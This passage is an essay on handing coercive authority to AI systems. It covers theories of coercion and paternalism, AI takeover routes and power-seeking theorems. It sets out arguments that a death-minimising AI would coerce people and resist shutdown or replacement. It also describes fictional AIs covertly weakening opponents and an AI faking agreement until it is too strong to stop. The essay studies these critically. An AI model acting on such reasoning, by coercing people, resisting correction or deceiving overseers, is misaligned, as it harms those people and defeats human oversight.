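# Giving AI Systems Coercive Authority: Protective Goals, Paternalism and the Risk of Violence

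## What does it mean to give an AI coercive authority?

Coercive authority is a recognised power to use force or penalties to make people comply. Governments hold most of it. Police officers arrest people, courts fine them, prisons confine them, and some states execute them. Giving an AI system coercive authority would mean handing part of this work to software. The software might only advise on whom to detain, or it might give the orders or even operate locks and drones by itself.

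An obvious reason to give an AI coercive authority is to protect people. A protective goal is the goal of keeping people from harm, whether they are the residents of one street or all of humanity. This definition doesn't mention force, so a designer might hope to give an AI the goal without letting it use force. Whether that is possible depends a good deal on what counts as coercion, which is harder to define than it looks.

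### Threats, offers and the baseline

Coercion means making someone act or refrain from acting by force or by the threat of a penalty. Kiener's article *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls these two means physical and volitional coercion. Physical coercion works on the body, as when a guard locks someone in a cell, and the prisoner need not do anything for it to succeed. Volitional coercion works through the person's choice. A robber who demands "your money or your life" needs the victim to hand over the wallet.

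Philosophers have spent most of their effort on the volitional kind, largely because of a 1969 article by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives his analysis in simplified form. A person P coerces a person Q out of doing some action A if and only if all of these hold:

1. P wants to stop Q from choosing A.
2. P tells Q something.
3. What P tells Q is that, if Q does A, P will make sure A turns out worse for Q than not doing it.
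4. Q believes this.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q holds back at least partly to avoid what P has announced.

So the robber coerces his victim if she believes his threat and pays him because of it. If she refuses and walks away, he has only attempted coercion.

The third condition is a problem because "P will bring about C if and only if Q does A" is the form of both a threat and an ordinary sale. Most theorists hold that threats coerce and offers do not, because a threat would leave the person worse off than in some comparison situation, called the baseline, and an offer would not.

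To apply the test, we take the half of the proposal whose outcome Q likes less and compare that outcome with the baseline. For the robber, that half is "if she keeps her valuables, he harms her". People do not normally suffer harm for keeping their valuables, so he is making a threat. For a travel agent, it is "if the customer does not pay, she gets no holiday". People do not normally get free holidays, so the agent is making an offer.

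"Normally" here can mean what usually happens (a statistical baseline) or what ought to happen (a moral baseline), and Nozick gave an example in which the two conflict. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does A. Against the statistical baseline this is an offer, since refusing only brings the usual beating. Against the moral baseline it is a threat, since nobody ought to be beating him at all. Nozick's answer was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two conflict, and the slave obviously prefers the moral one. Michael Gorr later wanted the recipient's preferences to govern every case. But then an electricity company coerces customers when it cuts them off for not paying, because they would rather have had the electricity for free.

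Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book became the standard starting point, put the moral baseline in charge. He asks whether P proposes to leave Q worse off than Q ought to be, which often comes down to violating Q's rights, and then whether Q has any reasonable choice except to give in. A threat to trample someone's flowers unless he kills a man meets the first requirement and fails the second. (Wertheimer did allow that other baselines suit other questions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* point out.)

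The choice of baseline matters more when the party making the proposal also governs. Suppose an AI runs a city's power grid and tells residents that their electricity will stay on if they stay indoors after ten. If people have a right to electricity, this is a threat on the moral baseline. On the statistical baseline, it depends on how the AI has acted in the past. If it has cut everyone's power every night for a year, keeping the power on is an improvement, so the same message is an offer. An AI with that much control over what normally happens could lower the baseline first and then make offers that look generous. That seems a very good reason not to base a rule against threats on statistics alone.

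Offers can be suspect too. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagined an employer who offers a destitute islander a pittance while preventing anyone from building a boat, and he counted the offer itself as coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests instead that the coercion lies in preventing the boat-building, which seems the cleaner reading. On either reading, anyone checking whether an AI coerces people has to look at what it does to their alternatives as well as what it proposes to them.

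The moral baseline has a serious defect too, because a governing AI told never to coerce could still do anything it judged rightful. On what Kiener calls moralised views, legitimate proposals do not coerce, so a police officer who legitimately tells a gunman "Drop the gun or I will shoot" is not coercing him. Defenders of non-moralised views reply that the officer and a robber both coerce, but only the robber does wrong. An AI that used the moralised definition could imprison half a city and conclude that it had coerced nobody, provided it judged the imprisonment rightful.

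Fines are among the clearest ways a state makes people comply, but neither baseline counts routine lawful penalties as coercive. A driver who parks illegally expects a fine and, let us assume, deserves one, so the fine leaves her no worse off than she would normally be or ought to be.

Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, avoids the comparison. On his account, a powerful agent coerces by using a large difference in power to constrain what someone else can do, either by disabling them directly or by threatening to. Grabbing, manacling and imprisoning people are central cases, whereas Nozick's analysis leaves them out. The criminal law also counts as coercive, even if nobody can say which particular burglaries it has deterred. Anderson thinks his account is more basic than the threat-based accounts, because in the cases they get right, this sort of power backs the threat.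 One drawback is that pressure between rough equals may not count as coercion, but this hardly matters for an AI with police powers. The account also covers locking, blocking and disabling, which such a system could do constantly without threatening anyone.

### Coercive power and authority

Coercive power is the ability to coerce people, while authority is a standing to give commands that others have reason to obey. A robber, for example, has coercive power but no authority. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) illustrates the difference with a policeman, who can restrict what people do, and a teacher, whose instructions give pupils a reason to act.

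AI alignment is the work of making an AI's behaviour conform to a set of norms. Their paper is about who should choose those norms, and they think coercive power is the more pressing worry there. A self-driving car that will not exceed a certain speed simply goes slower, without issuing a command to slow down.

On their view, the driver is coerced primarily by the person or organisation that defined the car's norms, and the AI is the means. They compare this to an abusive relationship in which one partner limits what the other can do with a bank account. That partner is still exercising control, even though it runs through a bank.

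Steingrüber and Baum suggest that an AI's norms may coerce its users, but they grant that this claim still needs a proper argument. They also hold that no coercion occurs where people can easily go elsewhere. If one shopping assistant refuses to order meat and another will order it, the refusal is no more coercive than a supermarket that stocks only vegan food. That changes once the first assistant becomes the standard way to shop. One remedy they discuss is to keep several differently aligned AIs available for every purpose. This is sensible for shopping but does little for policing, because people cannot choose which police force arrests them, and an AI with coercive authority is almost by definition one that they cannot leave.

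The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised October 2025) distinguishes three forms of authority, from weakest to strongest: a liberty to issue and enforce directives, a power to impose duties on people by issuing directives, and a full right to rule, to which the subjects' duties correspond. An older version of the entry illustrates the bare liberty with an army that occupies a territory after a just war. The army may be justified in coercing the inhabitants, but they may owe it no obedience and may even be justified in trying to escape.

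An AI could hold coercive authority in a thin sense if courts and officials accept that it is allowed to lock a door, even though nobody has a duty to obey it. Their acceptance is a social fact, but whether the AI deserves it is a question of legitimacy, which is the right to rule or use force, not just the ability to do so.

### Four degrees of delegation

"Giving" an AI such authority can mean very different arrangements. Take a hypothetical case, in which a man has threatened to kill his former partner and the authorities are considering whether to confine him to his home. There are at least four ways to involve an AI, all of them invented here for illustration:

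1. The AI advises. It estimates the danger, and a judge decides.
2. The AI decides and humans carry out the decision. It orders the confinement, and police officers go to the house and enforce it.
3. The AI acts under a human veto. It locks the doors itself, and a duty officer can unlock them.
4. The AI acts with no effective veto. It locks the doors, and nobody can open them, or nobody can in time to matter.

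The largest of these steps may be the one at which the AI starts to operate the locks. While police officers have to carry out the order, their doubts or even their laziness can keep the man from being confined. Once humans have only a veto, the same doubts and laziness can let the confinement go ahead, because it happens unless someone acts to stop it.

Arrangements for dividing authority between people and an AI also drift from their original design. A judge who always follows the AI's advice is the decision-maker mostly in name. A veto can fall out of use without anyone abolishing it if the duty officer has two hundred cases an hour or cannot tell a good confinement from a bad one. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from advanced AI, expects that with superintelligent systems (ones vastly better than people at nearly every cognitive task), humans might quickly find it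 hard to understand the choices AIs make for them, and might be tempted to defer to the AIs.

He also imagines a dictator who hands control of his army to an AI general. The dictator has a veto only as long as the general would give the army back when asked. If the general refuses, the dictator learns that he has no veto and may not have had one for some time.

### Three routes to coercive power

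An AI such as the AI general could be lawfully granted coercive power, seize it, or hold it under the command of a small group.

A lawful grant might be a statute that authorises robot police. Carlsmith would class this as a voluntary transfer, meaning that nobody manipulated or coerced the people who made it. He does not count even very large voluntary transfers as a loss of control, though he accepts that they can turn out badly. But voluntary is a weaker standard than lawful, since the dictator gives his army away voluntarily and may have had no right to it.

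When an AI seizes coercive authority, it is doing what Carlsmith calls "going rogue". It resists shutdown, escapes from the environment it runs in, acquires resources without permission or harms people to keep its power, and neither its user nor its designer intended this. Steingrüber and Baum's point about the primary coercer does not apply here, because the AI is coercing people on nobody's behalf, even though the developer may well be to blame.

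An AI commanded by a small group can cause harm without going rogue. If a dictator wants a neighbouring country's territory and his AI general takes it for him, the system is working as intended. AI-enabled coups are another example, in which a few people seize state power by relying on AI where earlier plotters needed human supporters.

These routes overlap, because a lawful grant of power can make a later seizure easier. Carlsmith describes a spectrum of takeovers according to how much power the AI had before it went rogue. At one end, an AI with almost no power escapes from a high-security laboratory. At the other, people have handed over companies, courts and militaries before the AI goes rogue. An AI that already runs the police has much less left to seize. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about people plotting a coup. They would have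 to trust the AI to take power for them and could not easily use other people to keep it in check, so a misaligned system might find it very easy to take power for itself. This is only an argument, but it is hard to see how the plotters could prevent that outcome.

### Protecting one person from another

Even when a well-behaved AI has been lawfully granted authority, its protective goal still poses a problem, because protecting one person from another usually means coercing the second. Immanuel Kant based his defence of state force on this point. He held that coercion hinders freedom, but so does any violation of a person's rights, so coercion that prevents a violation is "a hindrance to a hindrance to freedom", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. In the case of the man who has threatened his former partner, an AI instructed to protect people and never coerce them can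 warn her, offer her somewhere else to stay and try to talk him out of it. If he comes anyway, a literal reading requires the AI to let him through, because holding him back is coercion on any account that covers physical force. On less literal readings, the AI might be allowed to call police officers who will do the coercing, to coerce only people who are about to attack someone, or to do whatever leaves the least coercion in the world overall, which could permit a great deal of it. Protecting the man from his own choices, which is paternalism, would need yet another reading. These readings produce very different systems, and the instruction does not specify which one the designer meant.

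## Why might a goal of protecting people lead an AI to coerce them?

An AI instructed to protect people needs some way to compare its options. The natural choice is to count harms, and deaths are the easiest harm to count. Suppose the AI minimises expected deaths. For each option, it multiplies the number of people who might die by the probability that they will, and it picks the option with the lowest total. An AI that pursued this objective well would probably use a good deal of force, even though the objective contains no instruction to do so.

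One reason is that a goal of minimizing deaths doesn't account for freedom. A woman who stays home for the evening by choice and a woman the AI has locked in her home count the same, as long as both survive the night.

The total also leaves out how each death came about. Most people see a difference between killing someone and failing to save him, and criminal law usually treats the two very differently. But a drowned man adds one to the total whether the AI pushed him into the river or failed to fence it off. So leaving people alone is not a safe default for such an AI, because the deaths that result also count toward the total, and there are often many of them.

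Controlling people tends to reduce deaths. People die because they drive fast, drink, start fights and ignore advice, and an AI that can lock doors and stop cars can prevent more of these deaths than one that can only give advice. Force sometimes backfires, for example when people hide an illness from an authority that would confine them. A competent AI would then refrain from force, but only for as long as doing so saved lives.

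An AI that saves lives through its control also has a reason to keep that control. If it expects to prevent 100 deaths next year and expects its replacement to prevent 60, then by its own estimate 40 more people will die if it lets the operators switch it off. It has the same kind of reason to obstruct a court that might overrule it, or a rival system that would do the job less well. Philosophers call such reasons instrumental, because the AI wants control as a means of saving lives. It can have these reasons without fearing death or wanting power for its own sake. An AI that doubted its own estimates might treat the operators' wish to switch it off as a sign that it had made a mistake, but a goal of preventing deaths does not by itself make an AI doubt its estimates.

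### A flood warning

In a hypothetical case, a river has a 2% chance of flooding tonight, and 2,000 residents have ignored a warning to leave. If a flood would kill 5% of them, leaving them there results in 0.02 × 2,000 × 0.05 = 2 expected deaths. Removing them all by force causes 0.3 expected deaths, from road accidents, heart attacks and struggles on the stairs, so an AI that minimises deaths sends in the police. In 98% of such cases, no flood comes, and the police have forced 2,000 people from their homes at night without preventing any deaths.

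The obvious fix is to make the AI count coercion as a harm. Suppose each person it forces out counts as *p* deaths. Removing the 2,000 residents then counts as 0.3 + 2,000*p* deaths, while leaving them alone still counts as 2, so the AI would remove them whenever *p* is below (2 − 0.3)/2,000 = 0.00085. At that value, forcing out about 1,200 people is as bad as one death. A designer who thinks freedom matters more than that might set *p* at 0.001, and the AI would then leave the residents in their homes.

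If the chance of a flood rises to 20%, however, expected deaths rise to 20, and the AI's calculation favors removal whenever *p* is below (20 − 0.3)/2,000 = 0.00985. The AI with *p* = 0.001 now removes everyone, and it would do so at any chance above 2.3%. An error of less than half a percentage point in the forecast can therefore determine whether the police come, and the AI may well be the one making the forecast.

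Many people would accept coercion in this case, because a 20% chance of a flood that kills one person in twenty is serious, and some governments do order people out in such cases. However large it is, a finite penalty *p* only sets how much safety the AI must gain to justify coercion. A designer who wants to ban coercion needs a side constraint, which is a limit that holds even when breaking it would do more good.

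### Small chances of enormous harm

However heavily the AI weighs the harm of coercion, some disaster is large enough to outweigh it, even if that disaster is very unlikely. A 0.1% chance of losing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 8 million expected deaths. Suppose the AI could remove that chance by locking up a million people, perhaps everyone with the training to engineer a virus. If locking up one person counts as *p* = 0.001 deaths, locking up a million counts as 1,000 deaths, far fewer than the 8 million expected deaths it would prevent. Even if the chance of disaster were one in a million, the 8,000 expected deaths would still outweigh those 1,000.

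To keep the AI from confining people in the 0.1% case, the designer would have to set *p* above 8, so that confining one person counted as worse than eight deaths. With that setting, the AI would let seven people die rather than confine one person for an hour, which few people would call protection. The same reasoning can also favor killing. If the AI could remove the 0.1% chance only by killing the million, doing so would still reduce expected deaths by about 7 million.

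Such chances may not be far-fetched. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" holds that some invention may one day make civilisation very easy to destroy. An estimate of 0.1% is also nearly impossible to check, because nobody has a record of past extinctions to compare it with.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the term "rapid swamping" for agents who value some goal so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh the badness of disempowering people. Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the leading arguments that AI will seek catastrophic amounts of power, wants a reason to expect that anyone will build such an agent, since an AI's goals could be slightly wrong without being that wrong. Counting deaths seems to supply one. A designer can start with a decent goal, add a penalty for coercion that looks large enough for floods, and still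 get swamping when the AI multiplies possible deaths by their probabilities and adds up the results. Capping the total would prevent this, as would telling the AI to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. But with a cutoff, the AI would neglect real dangers that fell below it, and a great deal would depend on who set it.

### From the humanoids to perverse instantiation

Jack Williamson described most of this mechanism in his 1947 novelette "With Folded Hands". Small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town and offer their services for free, under a Prime Directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They soon replace the police officers and the bank tellers. They watch everything people do, forbid anything that might endanger anyone, and make those who resist happy by operating on their brains.

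Their inventor, Sledge, built the humanoids after his discoveries had led to a war that destroyed his planet. He made sure that no human could exploit them, which meant that he could not correct them either. He tries to destroy their home planet and fails. After their surgeons operate on him, he remembers nothing of his life and says he is content. Williamson later traced the story to his early childhood on a remote ranch in Mexico, where his frightened mother kept him in a crib for too long and he felt trapped by people he loved too much to hate.

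Isaac Asimov's robots follow a First Law, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Failing to protect someone therefore breaks the law, just as injuring them does. In Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four supercomputers called the Machines manage the world's economy in 2052. They begin to make small errors that damage people and companies connected with a society that opposes them. The robot expert Susan Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have extended the First Law from individuals to humanity as a whole and concluded that humanity needs them, so they are quietly weakening the people who might get rid of them.

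The Machines threaten nobody, so they coerce nobody on Nozick's analysis, but on Anderson's they probably coerce their opponents.

In later novels Asimov turned the Machines' reasoning into an explicit Zeroth Law, which puts the welfare of humanity above that of any individual. In *Opaque Benevolence*, an essay on the hidden rules of AI assistants, Dongre (2025) thinks this made the original laws less neat, because robots now had to weigh harm to a person against the greater good. He warns that "safety becomes indistinguishable from control" when nobody can question the system that decides what the greater good is.

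Yet Dongre also complains that today's assistants protect the user in front of them at the public's expense, which puts him on the side of the Zeroth Law. The more weight an AI gives to the public, the more easily it can justify force against the person in front of it. Dongre's remedy is to let people see and contest the trade-offs. That would help against rules that developers keep hidden, but seeing the rules is not enough. The humanoids told everyone about their Prime Directive, and knowing it did not help the town.

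Bostrom called part of this problem "perverse instantiation" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies explains that an AI perversely instantiates a goal when it achieves the goal as written, but in a way its programmers never thought of and would hate. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into a permanent grin. If the programmers rule out interfering with the muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. *Superintelligence 12*, the notes for an online reading group on the book, compares the idea to King Midas and the genies of folklore, and traces its application to AI back to Williamson's story.

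Bostrom also argued that modest goals do not make an AI stop. An AI that has to make a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it keeps producing and checking to reduce the tiny chance that it has failed. Danaher considers having the AI stop once it is, say, 95% sure. Bostrom's answer was that the AI might not reach 95% in any way that humans would find sensible, and Danaher admits he does not know what to make of this.

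People are always at some risk, so another camera or locked door will often slightly reduce the expected number of deaths. An AI that aims only to prevent deaths therefore has no reason to treat people as safe enough and stop adding such measures.

An AI with the goal of protecting people could coerce them without interpreting its instructions strangely. It might remove residents from a flood plain to keep them alive, as some mayors would order. This does not require a strange interpretation of the goal, unlike paralysing people's faces to make them smile, although a strange interpretation could certainly make things worse.

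### Theorems about power-seeking

In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters. He thought that people who fear this were projecting an alpha-male psychology onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute by using mathematics to study what agents with very different goals would have in common.

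They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. Each state carries a reward, and each action leads to new states with fixed probabilities. A policy tells the agent what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as:

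POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* at the start, which the agent can't influence. E averages over all the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave, such as being switched off, has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. If the agent can choose from ten places, the state's power is 10/11.

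To see how often an agent would choose to stay on, suppose it must end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in room A or in room B. The states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, in some order. Being switched off has the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders, so an agent that maximises its average reward avoids shutdown in the other four. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, it would accept shutdown in one of every hundred arrangements.

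Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind for environments where the options that follow one choice include a relabelled copy of the options that follow another. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's usual score. They also conjectured that agents that care about the far future almost as much as the present tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

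Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. Their results cover only optimal policies in finite environments where the agent can see everything relevant, and even very capable AIs rarely act optimally in complicated settings. Irregular randomness can break the symmetry that the proofs need. The results also give every arrangement of rewards equal weight, whereas designers usually try to choose a good one. Finally, they had no formal account of when seeking power means taking it from others.

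*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, relaxes the requirement of optimality. It covers "retargetable" agents, roughly those that choose different outcomes when someone changes their goal. These include any agent that decides by the expected utility of outcomes. Turner prefers this version, and on his website, TurnTrout, he calls the focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment.

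Thorstad mainly objects to judging how likely an agent is to do harm by counting the possible arrangements of values that favour it. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he is merely lucky not to be one, because he could not easily have ended up with them swapped. Including blackmail and murder as options produces many more arrangements that favour crime, but makes him no more likely to commit a crime. An AI that learns its values from reasonable training might be in the same position.

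He also imagines Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so engineers could neutralise dangerous agents by telling them about it. A defender might reply that any sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being switched off. If so, counting states was already a poor guide to how agents would treat shutdown.

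These seem like good objections to predicting an AI's behaviour by counting the goals it might have. They are much weaker when we know its goal. The AI in the flood example seeks control because control saves lives, and we can see that without counting possible goals.

Thorstad makes another point that matters more for a protective AI. Money would further many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, an AI that cared about freedom might find control useful and still decline to take it. The penalty *p* is a crude attempt to build in such care, and it fails when the stakes are large enough.

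Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim in a more general setting, where the agent may rank outcomes in any way. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney makes this idea precise in four ways, and on three of them, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the more powerful of two positions.

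But he also proves that no such measure can rank every pair of options, because different agents want different sorts of power. Agents that are easy to please want the power to prevent a few terrible outcomes, while those that are hard to please want the power to bring about a few excellent ones. A protective AI seems easy to please, since most futures suit it as long as nobody dies, so it mainly wants the power to stop things from happening. In a government, that would mean the power to impose bans, carry out inspections and lock doors.

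Tarsney thinks power-seeking is most predictable in agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Where an agent has many rivals and grabbing power is risky, he thinks the general argument for power-seeking may be of little use for predicting its behavior. If he is right, the amount of authority people give an AI affects how much more it will seek. An AI that already runs the police is much closer to absolute power than one that only advises a judge, and it has few rivals left who could make seizing more power risky.

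One person's power doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking, so they all have absolute power over the pizza. But he thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't give way. The 2,000 residents want to stay and the AI aims to move them out, so any power it gains over where they sleep reduces theirs.

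### Would a capable AI know what people meant?

One natural reply is that an AI intelligent enough to run a city should understand that people who ask for protection are not asking for brain surgery.

Thorstad develops this reply with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with only this goal. It listed sensible strategies. When he suggested the tumours, it refused because the aim was to save lives and end suffering. He thinks the frightening examples assume that engineers must hard-code a simple goal into an AI with little grasp of morality, and that language models do not have to be given goals that way.

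A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* makes a similar point about an AI ordered to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or disturbing the world. The commenter asks why we should assume that the AI can understand the part about the paperclips if it can't understand the part about not killing people.

Bostrom anticipated the objection that an AI would understand what its programmers meant. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," he wrote, as quoted in the IEET summary. But if its final goal is to make people happy, the programmers' intentions would matter only as a means to that goal. Similarly, a tax lawyer may know what parliament meant by a rule and still use a loophole in it. The AI might study the programmers' intentions so that it could fake agreement until it was too strong for them to stop.

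This shows that understanding an intention is different from being moved by it, but not that an AI which understands will fail to care. Bostrom's picture also fits language models poorly, because it has programmers writing the goal in code. A language model learns from text what people mean by "safe" and "happy", and developers can use that understanding when they train the model to pursue goals. That should make it easier to give an AI the intended goal, though it doesn't guarantee success. GPT-4o's refusal is good evidence that it understood but weaker evidence that it cared, since a model pretending to care would have given the same answer. How models behave when they have power over others is a separate question that needs experiments.

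The objection has another weakness when the goal is protection. It works best against the tumours and the frozen smiles, which almost everyone agrees nobody meant. Suppose the AI in the flood example understands the city council and cares only about doing what the council meant. Some councillors would want the 2,000 residents forced out, others would let them stay and take their chances, and most probably never thought about it. Even if the AI followed their intentions as faithfully as it could, it might still send in the police, because many people think that protecting someone sometimes includes coercing them.

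## When may an AI overrule people for their own good?

An AI might force 2,000 people out of their homes before a flood to protect the rescue crews who would otherwise have to go in after them, or to protect the residents from their own decision to stay. Only the second reason makes the evacuation paternalistic, because paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, without consent, for that person's own good.

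The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, by the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin, splits this into three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting Z if:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. X does this without Y's consent.
3. X does it only because X believes it will make Y better off, or otherwise serve Y's interests, values or good.

None of these conditions requires force. A doctor who tells a dying man that he is fine, to spare him distress, acts paternalistically without coercing him. So an AI that obeyed a rule against coercion could still lie to people for their own good. Coercion also need not be paternalistic, as when a police officer arrests a robber.

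The word "only" in the third condition is a problem because people who interfere usually have several reasons. Dworkin's 1971 essay *Paternalism* describes how the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld a law requiring motorcycle helmets on the ground that injured riders might end up living at public expense. Dworkin thought this reasoning very dubious. An AI could use it to justify almost any interference, since nearly every injury costs someone money. One way to test such a claim is to ask whether the AI would still interfere if the person had paid those costs in advance.

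### Mill, Feinberg and Dworkin

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill's harm principle holds that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, never just for the adult's own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill applied it to a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may seize him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge might hold, the officer should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think. An AI that forecasts in probabilities is hardly ever certain, so Mill's rule would nearly always require it to warn people and let them decide.

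Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, put more weight on how people make their choices. He rejected hard paternalism, which protects competent adults even from their fully voluntary choices, but accepted soft paternalism, which protects them only from choices that are not voluntary enough. Arneson (2005) explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that a choice can fail to be voluntary enough because of duress, a factual mistake, bad reasoning or an emotional state that prevents clear thought. Feinberg also thought that a choice must be more voluntary when the possible harm is greater or harder to reverse. In an article quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism*, he allowed the state to intervene temporarily to find out whether a choice is voluntary.

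An AI could easily use this sliding standard to get around the rule, although the standard seems sensible for human judges. Nobody chooses with complete information and perfect calm. If the AI demands more and more of both as the danger rises, it can reject every dangerous choice as not voluntary enough, which is hard paternalism in practice. The standard therefore needs an upper limit that ordinary people can meet.

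Dworkin went further than Feinberg. He asked which restrictions fully rational people would accept in advance, knowing that they are sometimes ignorant or weak-willed, and compared these restrictions to insurance policies. He thought people would want some protection against decisions that are dangerous and irreversible, or made under great pressure. For suicide, he suggested a waiting period but no outright ban. People would also want limits on these restrictions, because lawmakers can be ignorant and ill-willed too. Dworkin therefore put a heavy burden of proof on the authorities and required them to use the least restrictive way of achieving their aim, even if it costs more.

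### A patient, a mountaineer and a vaccine

If a man with a high fever pulls out his drip and heads for the hospital door because he thinks the nurses are kidnappers, Mill, Feinberg and Dworkin would all let an AI lock the door for a while. Mill made an exception for delirium, Feinberg would say that the man's choice depends on a mistake, and Dworkin's rational people would surely want someone to stop them in that state.

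Suppose the man's fever drops, and he now understands that leaving may kill him but still wants to go. Feinberg would have the AI open the door, while a hard paternalist might keep it locked. If the AI treated his wish to leave as proof of confusion, it would never have to open the door. It therefore has to test his understanding another way, perhaps by asking where he is and what will happen to him if he leaves.

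Interfering with the mountaineer is harder to justify. Suppose she has studied a route, knows that one in fifty climbers dies on it, and wants to go. Mill would warn her, and Feinberg would protect her choice. Dworkin would probably agree with them, because he thought a ban on climbing could take away something central to a person's life, whereas wearing a seat belt barely inconveniences a driver.

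The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates weak paternalists, who interfere only when people choose means that would defeat their own ends, from strong paternalists, who also overrule ends they consider mistaken. A weak paternalist could stop the climber if her rope had a flaw she didn't know about, but only a strong paternalist could stop her if she knew all the relevant facts and cared more about the summit than her safety.

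When a population refuses a vaccine, the refusal may also harm other people. If the vaccine protects only those who take it, forcing it on them is paternalism, and informed refusers are in much the same position as the climber. If it also stops them from infecting others, the harm principle may allow coercion. But on Feinberg's view, harm that people voluntarily accept isn't a reason to restrict anyone.

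Suppose an AI predicts that an infectious disease will kill 1,000 people, 900 of them adults who understood the risk and refused the vaccine. The other 100 are babies too young to be vaccinated and people for whom the vaccine doesn't work. An AI that only counts deaths would use all 1,000 to justify compulsory vaccination, but only the 100 provide a justification that isn't paternalistic. Those 100 deaths may still be enough to justify compulsion, particularly if no milder measure would prevent them.

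Compulsion can also give people something they want. Dworkin's example is a limit on working hours that every employee favours but each would be tempted to break. Similarly, everyone might want high vaccination rates but hope to avoid being vaccinated themselves. An AI would need evidence that people want to be compelled, and it has little reason to assume this of a population that is refusing the vaccine.

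### Consent in advance

Odysseus ordered his men to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, because he knew that the Sirens' song would change his mind. Ethicists call arrangements like this Ulysses contracts, after his Latin name. Dworkin thinks the crew may ignore Odysseus's pleas because he asked them to beforehand. A modern version might be a man who tells his car never to start when he has been drinking. He may be furious when the car refuses, but he consented to the refusal when he gave the instruction.

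Feinberg also let people bind their future selves, but he did not accept that a future self's expected regrets justify interference now. Arneson gives the example of young people who choose to smoke while knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. On Feinberg's view, their choice stands. By the same reasoning, correctly predicting that people will be grateful later would not give an AI permission to overrule them now.

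Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) rely on consent to deal with a similar worry. In *Positive Alignment*, they propose AI systems that actively help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They warn that this could become paternalism if a system has hidden beliefs about the good life, pushes users towards a narrow set of values and defends this as benevolent. They therefore distinguish consented guidance, in which users authorise an AI to help them live up to their own higher-order goals, such as drinking less, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. They also think people should be able to choose an AI that just follows instructions.

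This is a good rule for an assistant, but people cannot choose which AI polices them. In the case of governments, Dworkin argues that citizens consent to a system in which elected representatives may protect them in certain limited ways. Whether similar consent could give an AI a right to rule is a question of legitimacy.

Consent is also weaker evidence when the AI has helped to produce it. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on AI systems with humanlike manners, points out that someone who has gradually handed over her judgement to a system may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement. It recommends looking at how she decided, including whether she had real alternatives and could have disagreed. A Ulysses contract with an AI would be safer if the person drew it up, with narrow terms and an end date, before relying on that AI. Someone other than the AI should also decide when it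 applies.

### What if the AI really does know better?

Much of Mill's case against paternalism depends on outsiders being bad judges of what is good for someone else. He argued that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else, and care more about how their lives go. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions, which may be false or may not fit the particular person. In the nineteenth century, James Fitzjames Stephen replied that nobody had shown most adults to be such good judges of their own interests.

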